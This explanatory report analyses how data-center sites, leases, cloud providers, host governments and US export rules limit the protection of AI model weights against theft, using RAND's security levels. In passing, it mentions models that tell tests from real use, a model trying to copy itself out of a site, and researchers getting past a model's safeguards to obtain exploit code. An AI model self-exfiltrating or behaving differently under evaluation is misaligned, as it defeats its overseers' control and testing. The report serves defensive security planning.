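# How data-center sites and compute contracts limit the later security of AI model weights

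## What is protected, and why the site is chosen years earlier

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A leading language model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and together with the architecture (the plan of how the numbers combine) they are enough to run it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet, which lets them refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without those controls. The weights are stored in data centers, buildings full of AI chips, and the company that trained the model often owns neither the building nor the chips. The company chooses the site, the landlord and the country years before it trains the models that will run there. Those choices limit how well anyone can protect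 the weights later, especially against attacks by states.

### Weights as an asset

A model's weights contain nearly everything that was expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND that supplies the vocabulary for most later work, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model. RAND priced that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

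The owner of a model cannot take back stolen weights. The nearest well-documented parallel is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that if the developer later wants to withdraw the model, hosting sites can delete the file, which stops casual users. But people who have already downloaded it can host it elsewhere, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. The owner of stolen weights has the same problem, and a thief has no reputation or license to lose. The model's training to refuse harmful requests offers little protection after a theft, because it is part of the weights and the new holder can remove it with further training.

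Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation. By contrast, a new training method may be only a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart (2025), a co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI from states, points out in the talk *Security*. Many researchers must know the method to do their work. Few people need to read the weights themselves. Most only need the model to run, so a company can let them use it through an interface that returns answers without giving access to the file.

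How much the weights' size protects them depends on the building. Copying out one terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a network link of 10 gigabits per second. If the hardware caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, it takes about 93 days, long enough for someone to notice. A cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out on a drive, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how well caps work even on the network. Some thought them an excellent tool that legitimate users would hardly notice, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work.

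Security is worth planning over a site's twenty-year life because the site will hold a long succession of models, each most worth stealing when it is newest, and a weakness in the building carries over from one to the next. Any single model seems to need protection for much less time. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a stolen model loses its advantage quickly, and there is little point in guarding it once an equally capable model is free to download. Thiergart adds that a rival who has caught up gains a stronger motive for sabotage, which calls for many of the same defenses.

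### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to armed break-in. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each, which is the protection a system needs against that class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
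| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is vulnerable | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
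| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states, of which there are only a handful | Weights on a network with no outside connection |

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the two highest levels. Their views ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The definitions reflect this disagreement. A system at SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible at that time and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. RAND also exempts weights in production use, meaning those serving customers, from the isolated network in the last row, and calls for new hardware to protect them.

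Higher security levels place more requirements on the building. For physical security at SL1, RAND lists only "data centers of cloud providers". SL2 adds guards and visitor logs, and SL3 adds sweeps for intruders and hidden devices. SL4 bans personal devices near the weight store and requires protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks, in which a spy reads secrets from the electromagnetic and other signals that equipment gives off. At SL5 nobody enters unsupervised, and the protection must match US government requirements for Top Secret compartmented information. The number of independent layers of defense also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

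A company can roll out a new login rule in a week, but shielding a finished data hall takes longer, and RAND warns that some of the SL5 measures may take years. IAPS concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterwards, and is sometimes the only way to have it. Strong software also cannot make up for a weak building. RAND states that spending on defenses against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another, because a thief needs only one way in.

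### Who controls what in a rented data center

That would be manageable if one company ran everything, but usually several companies are involved. In Hawesville, Kentucky, TeraWulf is turning the site of a closed aluminum smelter into a data center for Anthropic. According to TeraWulf's energy plan for the state government (TeraWulf, 2026), TeraWulf builds the buildings and permanent infrastructure for $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion and will keep about 95 full-time employees, while Anthropic pays about $10 billion for the servers and adds its own staff.

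When an AI company leases a data center, it controls the weights, the software and which of its staff may access them. The landlord usually controls the building, power and cooling, and often the doors and guards. Landlords are increasingly investment vehicles. In August 2026, Macquarie announced a platform that will develop, operate and lease purpose-built data centers to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). Funds managed by Macquarie will own the platform jointly with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

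Many AI companies instead rent from a cloud provider. The provider runs the control plane, the software for creating, managing and repairing customers' machines, and its technicians replace failed parts. The largest providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers and often own the building and the chips as well. The chips may also belong to someone else. Forkast, a news site, describes special-purpose companies that buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Such a lessor may never send anyone into the building, but it owns hardware that has held weights and can ordinarily reclaim that hardware if the lessee defaults.

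Contractors get some of the closest access to the site, much of it before the first weights arrive. IAPS warns that an attacker could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. RAND's SL3 therefore covers the whole supply chain, and RAND gives air conditioners as an example.

The host government makes the laws that bind every other party. It can license the site or close it, order a landlord or provider to cooperate, search the building and, in an extreme case, seize it. RAND includes military takeover among its 38 attack methods, but its analysis otherwise mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. It cautions that companies will have a much harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power for operations on their own soil.

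The AI company has the most to lose from a theft, but it can order improvements only in its own part. If it needs a shielded room, the landlord has to agree to build one. If it wants the provider's technicians kept away from its machines, the provider has to change its tools. A lease with either of them does not bind a government. Even the AI company has less incentive to prevent a theft than the public would want. IAPS argues that private firms tend to spend too little on preventing breaches because they do not bear all of the harm to national security. The *security ceiling* of a site or contract is the highest level of security it can reach by a given date without rebuilding or renegotiation, and most of what sets it is outside the AI company's sole control.

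### The order of events

TeraWulf announced its purchase of the Hawesville campus in February 2026 and signed for the electricity on March 20. Anthropic's lease followed on July 6. In its lease announcement, TeraWulf (2026) said it expected the first capacity in the second half of 2027 and the full campus by early 2028. The lease runs for 20 years, into the late 2040s.

Other large projects have moved at a similar speed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and permits, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt of power capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. These figures understate the lead time that matters for security, because Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing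 or construction becomes visible or appears in a local permit. By then, someone has already chosen the country, the plot and usually much of the design.

A developer learns what its models can do long after it chooses a site, and not always reliably. It has to wait until around the end of training to test whether the finished model can help with weapons or hacking. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The tests have also become harder to trust because models now more often tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

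By that time the weights have existed for weeks or months, on machines at a site chosen years before. To deal with the delay, RAND suggests applying strong protection by default to any potentially risky model that nobody has yet assessed, but this works only where the site can supply that protection.

Weights are files, so a company that finds its model dangerous after training could copy them to a safer site and erase the original. This might work well for a model that only a small research team uses, because such a team needs few chips. A model with millions of users needs a great many, and customers expect it to be online at all hours. Secure capacity on that scale takes as long to build as any other large data center, so the company can move such a model only if it, or someone else, started building years earlier.

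### The state of protection in 2026

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They also found that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, and that protection varies widely between companies. Some developers have committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, roughly SL3, while others have made no public commitment. A coordinated effort could close some of the gaps fairly soon, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Thiergart similarly estimated in May 2025, though informally, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few were perhaps starting on SL4, and some were much further behind.

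The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by such attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Weights have also leaked by other means. RAND counted one case by 2024, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and its notes point to models from Meta and Mistral. Both leaked through people who had received copies legitimately.

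The December 2025 finding also needs an update. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, writes that criminals who breached the AI company Fireworks in October 2026 reached data that included a few customers' unfinished model weights. The second of these breaches came through an outside cloud provider. The attackers were after money, so the case shows little about how sites would fare against a state, except that the attackers needed far fewer resources than a state has. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still ranks protecting weights from top-tier attackers among the field's hardest problems. Confidential computing uses chip features meant to keep data unreadable to the machine's operator during processing, but even its most advanced versions depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

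A company that signs a lease in 2026 is therefore guessing how secure the site can be made by the time a dangerous model runs there, perhaps in 2030 or 2035, and whose consent that will take.

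## Estimating the highest security a site can reach

Anyone who knows a site's lease and building plans can estimate its security ceiling. The method below was developed for this report and has no official standing. It splits a site into seven layers, scores each on RAND's scale of SL1 to SL5 for a given date, and takes the lowest score as the ceiling.

### Seven layers and who can change them

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft from an industry task force that Thiergart co-leads, divides protection into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain. This division suits a company that controls the whole site. A tenant also depends on the host government, the provider's software and its own contracts, so the method used here makes each of these a layer. Supply chain risks count against the layer where the part ends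 up, so tampering with a cooling unit, for example, lowers the building's score.

| Layer | Who can change it | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Country: laws, courts, security services | The host government | Impossible for the AI company, which can only leave |
| Land and building: plot, walls, shielding, entrances | The landlord | Impossible for the plot, years for shielding, months for doors and sensors |
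| Chips: their built-in protections | The chip maker, or whoever pays for new chips | Years |
| Network: links out of the hall and limits on them | The AI company, with the landlord or provider | Weeks for settings, months for new equipment |
| Provider's systems: control plane, repair tools | The provider | Months if it already offers a separate version, years if it has to build one |
| People: vetting, escorts, who may enter | Each employer, for its own staff | Weeks for entry rules, months for vetting |
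| Contract: what the AI company may do or demand | Everyone who signed | Weeks before signing; afterwards only when the others agree, or at renewal |

The times are rough estimates, but there is evidence for both ends of the range. At the slow end, Thiergart and colleagues write that security features in AI chips take years to develop, and that a company can influence them only by approaching the chip maker during the design phase. At the fast end, OpenAI tightened its own research clusters within weeks in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused model runs that could execute code or reach the internet, soon reopened a more limited path, and then worked through its workloads one at a time. Although OpenAI controlled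 everything it needed to change, the work still brought great cost and delay, and many workloads for its new model Astra were still on hold on August 18.

### Why the weakest layer sets the ceiling

Let L_i(t) be the highest level whose requirements layer i can satisfy at date t, with the building as designed and the contracts as signed. The ceiling is the minimum over the seven layers:

C(t) = min L_i(t)

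Work that the lease already provides for counts towards a score. Tearing open a finished hall does not.

The ceiling is the level of the weakest layer because, as RAND points out, strong defenses in one place do not make up for a gap in another. Suppose six layers are at SL5 and the provider's systems are at SL2. The average is about 4.6, but a criminal gang that breaks into the provider's repair tools still gets the weights. Spending on the other six layers does not raise the ceiling until the provider fixes its tools.

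The contract's score is the highest level whose measures the AI company can carry out itself or compel others to carry out, since nobody steals weights by attacking a contract. If a level requires vetting everyone who can touch the servers, and the provider hasn't agreed to vet its technicians, the contract scores below that level even if the technicians are honest.

A strong layer can partly make up for a weak one. Chips that keep all data encrypted outside the processor and run only approved code would make it matter less who operates the servers. An assessor should then give the provider's systems a higher score, but only for the attacks that the chips stop. Thiergart and colleagues found large gaps in the chips on sale in early 2026. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the protection of the chip's memory depends on a secure area in the host server's main processor. The makers of commercial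 chips also do not claim that their products resist physical attacks, so a technician who can open the machine remains a threat.

A building's score also falls when attackers improve, even if the building hasn't changed, and a country's score falls if its government passes a law that gives its agencies access. Companies often keep copies of the same weights at several sites, so a model's protection is limited by the lowest ceiling among those sites.

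### A 100 MW hall, scored for 2028 and 2030

In an invented but ordinary case, an AI company signs a 15-year lease in mid-2026 for a 100 MW hall in the United States. The hall has room for tens of thousands of AI chips and opens in 2028. The landlord builds it to normal commercial standards on a campus with other tenants. A cloud provider installs and runs the servers, at first on the same control plane it uses for all its customers. The contract requires the provider to move the hall to a separate control plane by the end of 2029 and lets the AI company vet and exclude the provider's staff. The AI company fills half the hall with chips in 2028 and the rest in 2029, and by 2030 it runs its strongest models only on the newer half.

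| Layer | 2028 | 2030 | Reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | SL5 | SL5 | The example does not count the US government as an attacker |
| Land and building | SL3 | SL3 | Guards and regular sweeps, but no shielding against TEMPEST attacks |
| Chips | SL3 | SL4 | Newer chips have better built-in protection |
| Network | SL4 | SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data from the start, but no air gap, because the hall serves customers |
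| Provider's systems | SL2 | SL4 | Shared control plane until the end of 2029 |
| People | SL3 | SL4 | Stricter vetting reaches the provider's staff over two years |
| Contract | SL4 | SL4 | The clauses for SL4 are there, those for SL5 are not |
| Ceiling | SL2 | SL3 | |

In 2028 the shared control plane limits the hall to SL2. By 2030 the provider has replaced it, and the building is the weakest layer, at SL3. The company can do little about that, because SL4 requires TEMPEST protection, and protecting a whole hall means shielding the walls, cable entries and power feeds during construction.

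If the company instead pays the landlord in mid-2026, before construction starts, to include shielding in the design, the building reaches SL4 in both years. The site's ceiling in 2028 is still SL2, because the provider's systems are the same as in the original plan, but in 2030 it is SL4 instead of SL3. The shielding looks like wasted money when the site opens, but by the time it would make a difference, adding it would require rebuilding. It also raises the ceiling only if the rest of the plan holds. If the contract had not required the provider to separate its control plane, the 2030 ceiling could have been SL2 even with the shielding.

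Each score is a guess, and the errors don't average out, because a site's level is its lowest score. The shielded hall will reach SL4 in 2030 only if the newer chips, the separate control plane and the vetting all arrive on time. If each has an 80% chance and the three are independent, the chance that all three arrive on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The company then has roughly even odds of having the site it needs, even though each improvement is likely. If a single cause, such as a provider in financial trouble, would delay all three, the chance is closer to 80%, the maximum.

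### What the AI companies require

Whether SL2 or SL4 is enough depends on the model. Among the safety frameworks of the three largest AI developers, Google's is the most specific about the security a model needs. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organization GovAI, describes this level as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples are background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated insider-risk team and threat hunting with round-the-clock response. The example hall would not meet this level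 in 2028 but would in 2030, even without the shielding.

Two clauses weaken Google's requirement. First, Google may also judge security adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, so a Google data hall can pass with weaker security if rivals protect such models poorly. Second, Google may wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose specific measures, because it cannot always anticipate what future models will need. Waiting is reasonable for software measures, but it is too late for measures that must be designed into the building.

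Anthropic used to state its security requirement in terms of attackers. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, required weights under the ASL-3 Security Standard to be highly protected against non-state attackers. This resembles RAND's SL3, but with a large exception. According to Anthropic's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's influence, whereas the previous version excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and under a state's influence. The exception matters for rented sites because many insiders there work for someone other than the tenant.

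Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across Anthropic's deployed models. Goals are easier to revise than a fixed standard, and Anthropic updated the roadmap in April after meeting two of its goals. Version 3.3 of the policy took effect in May. Anyone who judges a twenty-year site against Anthropic's plans is therefore using a document that can change several times before the data hall opens.

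OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists security practices that the company will require for models with "High" capability, among them layered defenses that include data-center security, strict limits on access, vetting of suppliers and independent audits. It names no security level, and readers can't tell from the list which attackers the measures would stop. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, overstates the problem in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by saying that OpenAI commits to no concrete security measures, since the list is fairly long.

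For models at the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The site where a Critical model is trained therefore needs protection from the start, even if the model never leaves it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and applied its strictest controls to all Astra workloads. It also announced that it would revise the framework.

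OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Its conditions are stricter than Google's. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The frameworks contain little about weights stored in a partner's building. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and European Union requirements, mentions access controls and inspections for "hosting infrastructure" and screening for contractors, but doesn't distinguish rented sites from OpenAI's own. Google DeepMind describes penetration tests of Google's security infrastructure, in which hired hackers try to break in. Anthropic's non-binding plans for ASL-3, from October 2024, included regular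 audits of its cloud environments for misconfiguration, which would check Anthropic's settings but not the cloud provider's own systems. None of these passages specifies how secure a landlord's data hall has to be, so an AI company that wants a particular level of security has to write it into the lease.

### The timetable for SL5

The SL5 Task Force works towards a much higher requirement. It aims for American AI companies to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that houses the project, gives three to six months. The draft standard considers attacks on the scale of 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. The main argument for such protection applies to a company close to automating AI research, and the institute expects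 that on the present path automated research will arrive before SL5.

"Available" here means that every measure that takes more than six months to add is already in place. According to the table of layers, a company can change network settings, entry rules and some vetting within six months, but it cannot shield a hall, obtain better chips or get a new control plane from its provider in that time. The example hall cannot reach SL5 in 2030 even with its shielding, because SL5 requires far more of the building than protection against simple TEMPEST attacks. Given the construction times that Epoch AI found, a site needs the right design by 2026 or 2027 to be ready for SL5 in 2028 or 2029.

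The Task Force may miss its dates. Nevo wrote in a 2025 essay that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states. The essay calls for small government pilot sites, followed by full-scale facilities that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Like RAND, Thiergart expected in 2025 that SL5 would need the government's help. The draft standard leaves open whether private staff vetting can be enough for SL5 or whether the government must take part. If the government must take part, the people layer of a purely private site will stay at SL4 unless the law changes.

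The draft also confines each weight enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights, to one facility and caps the data that can leave it. Larger transfers between sites must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say this rule may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, and they list the question as open. If the rule stands, the size of a company's largest campus limits the models it can train at SL5, and the company sets that size when it buys the land and signs the power contract.

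### Common errors and blind spots

Compliance certificates are evidence that a company runs its security program competently, but people often read them as security levels. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, cites ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period. Neither shows which attackers a given data hall can stop, and the certified part of the business may not include that hall. Government approvals come closer but are still only a start. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build SL5 on top of Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems with secret data, which already incorporate FedRAMP High, the strict federal baseline for unclassified systems. A provider that holds both approvals still lacks everything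 the SL5 standard adds.

Another easy mistake is to score a plan as if it were a fact. A chip maker's announcement of a feature for 2029 supports only a guess about 2030. Reputation doesn't raise a score either, so an AI company with an excellent security team scores no higher on the building layer if its landlord built an ordinary warehouse. Requirements also go out of date. Nevo's essay criticizes Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties. That criticism was correct in 2025 but became outdated with version 3.1.

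The method has limits even when the scoring is careful. RAND defines its levels in words, so two sensible assessors can differ by a level on the same layer. Whole-number scores also leave out much detail, as "2+" shows. Scores above SL3 can hardly be checked, because commercial testers cannot imitate a state's best operations. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, which would supply some of the missing evidence if the agencies shared their results.

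The ceiling also measures only protection against theft. A site whose weights are hard to steal might still be easy to sabotage, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the list of building requirements changes when the threat includes sabotage. The ceiling does not measure how well the site would contain a model that tries to copy itself out, either. Many of the same defenses apply, but the first draft of the SL5 standard includes no measures designed specifically for that case.

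## Choosing a country: which governments can reach the weights

An AI company can renegotiate a contract or buy new chips, but it cannot change the laws of the country where it keeps its weights. Governments can reach the weights in three ways. The host government has power over the building and the people who work in it. The government of the cloud provider's home country can give the provider orders, wherever the servers are. The US government also controls where American AI chips may go, and since 2025 it has tried to control some models as well. Encryption, foreign ownership and treaties each protect against only some of these powers.

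### The host government

Police can seize servers with a warrant, regulators can inspect sites they license, and many countries have emergency laws that let the government take over private property. A government can also order the landlord's or provider's local staff to help and forbid them to tell the AI company. A technician who faces prison for refusing will probably cooperate, even if the provider vetted them carefully.

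A government that seizes an encrypted backup of the weights gets nothing useful if the key is in another country. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which exposes them to anyone who can open the machine. The company can make its machines fetch the key from its home country at every start, and refuse to send it at the first sign of trouble. If someone then cuts the power, the readable copy disappears from memory. This helps against police who arrive openly, but does little against a technician who has been copying the memory of running machines for months.

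Some governments can also legally require a company to remove encryption. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers order this in secret, for encryption that the company itself applied. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for iCloud backups from British users, after press reports that it had received such an order.

Foreign ownership gives little protection, even in countries with strong courts. In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. It suspended the order in November, after China had restricted exports of the company's chips. Investment treaties often promise compensation for seized property, but payment does not undo the copying of weights, and the owner may never learn that someone copied them.

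If an AI company counts the host government as an attacker, the country layer scores low for any hall that runs the model. Spending more on the building barely raises that score, so the company's only real choice is what to put there.

### The provider's home government

The best-known law of this kind is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed during a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. A valid order under the act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad. Prosecutors generally need a warrant for the content, and a warrant requires evidence of a crime, so the act is a poor tool for collecting model weights. It also adds little for an American AI company, because US courts can already give orders to the company itself. It matters more to a French or Korean developer that rents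 from an American cloud.

The act does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data, so a customer who keeps the keys outside the provider's systems can leave the provider with nothing readable to hand over. This protects stored weights better than weights in use in a hall where the provider runs the control plane, and the same is true against the host government.

Putting a foreign subsidiary in charge does not put the weights out of the US government's reach if the American parent still controls the data. European sovereign clouds try to end that control by having a separate local company run operations. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud providers to protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign government access that would conflict with European law. If US and European demands conflict, the provider has to decide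 which government to disobey, and the AI company has no say.

Other governments have wider powers over their own companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work. A data hall in Malaysia run by a Chinese provider is therefore exposed to the Chinese government as well as the Malaysian one.

### Data embassies

Some governments have offered to limit their own access to data stored in their territory. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps backups of important state databases in a data center in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's space there without permission. People call this a data embassy because its protection resembles a diplomatic mission's.

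Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to business. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation, which described three kinds of hub. In the "virtual hub", the kind least like a traditional embassy, a provider in Saudi Arabia could hold its customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state.

For a private AI company, this promise has three weaknesses:

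- Immunity belongs to states. Estonia can insist on its treaty with Luxembourg, while a company in a hub has to persuade its own government to insist on its behalf.
- The foreign law comes with a foreign government. An American company that puts a Saudi hall under US law has replaced Saudi courts with American ones, which could reach the company anyway.
- The host still supplies the electricity and polices the roads, and many of the workers live under its laws. A treaty makes a secret intrusion illegal but no harder.

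A data embassy is most useful for encrypted backups, which were its original purpose. The treaty behind it removes the host's lawful ways of demanding access, and encryption prevents much of the unlawful access. For a hall that runs a valuable model, the treaty mainly makes a breach more politically damaging for the host, so its value depends on how much the host needs the other government's goodwill ten or fifteen years later.

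### The AI Diffusion Rule

US export law can affect a data center through its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, can require a license to ship advanced American chips to a country and can attach security conditions to the license. It can also control technology, including information.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the export control list for the first time. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no existing model met the threshold, and that the threshold would rise automatically as open-weight models improved. The control would thus have stayed aimed at weights that offered a thief an advantage over open models. One clause, reproduced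 in ETO's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States.

The rule sorted countries into three groups. The first held the United States and 18 close allies. The second held most of the world and faced limits on chip imports. The third held Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS would presumptively deny a license to export controlled weights to any company without its headquarters, or its parent's, in the first group.

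The most useful part for anyone choosing a site is the list of conditions that BIS wrote for approved data-center operators:

- **Training.** Operators could not train a controlled model outside the allied countries without permission. They could fine-tune one there, using up to 25% of the computation of the original training.
- **Storage.** Controlled weights could go to a middle-group country only if a company from an allied country owned or operated the facility and the facility met the security conditions.
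- **Serving.** Operators could sell access to models, and rent out chips for running them, without these limits.
- **Concentration.** An American company with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. Companies from other allied countries could place no more than 7% of theirs in any single country outside the group.

The security conditions went well beyond ordinary commercial practice. Operators had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. They also had to meet the FedRAMP High baseline, with a yearly outside assessment, and build server areas without windows. They had to cap the data sent through each interface that could reach the weights at the amount needed for legitimate use. If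 the weights could still leak through an interface within six months, it could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering prompts. For one terabyte of weights, this restriction covered any interface faster than about half a megabit per second.

These conditions resemble a mixture of RAND's SL3 and SL4. They remain a good model for a lease, but they protect less against the host government. Operators needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", but BIS did not explain what procedure would stop police sent by that government. Part of the protection was political, because an operator's approval in a middle-group country could lapse if the US or the host government ended their agreement.

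The conditions were barely applied. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, though many writers have treated the announcement as its end. Commerce had simply told its officers to ignore the rule. The weight-storage condition was still in the government's online code of regulations in August 2026 (eCFR, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*). Commerce formally repealed the rule only in late 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter.

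For well over a year, a company building abroad faced a rule on weights that was legally binding but unenforced, and that a new official could in principle have started enforcing. A company that designed its data hall to meet the January 2025 conditions anyway now has a safer hall, but it spent money that its competitors saved.

### The June 2026 directive

The US government gave far less notice the next time it tried to control a model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

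According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a Commerce Department letter it received on June 12 required the company to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

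The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI lead, said the bypass enabled "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws it revealed were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all of them could produce the same exploit code.

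Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. BIS can send one without public notice or consultation. Commerce had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but Rozenshtein believes this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

It is doubtful that the law allows this. Commerce's letter covered taking the models out of the country and their "release" to foreigners inside it, which export law can treat as an export to the person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the answer receives no technology, because the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS itself wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The government's best reply is probably that a rival could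 distill the model by training its own on many of the original's answers. The essay argues that this is weak too, because giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export under the rules, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

Export law applies much more clearly to the weights themselves than to remote use. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay regard weights as technology in the legal sense, so giving them to a foreigner or sending them abroad probably counts as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote use, but no new act is needed for the law to cover a copy of the weights in a foreign data center.

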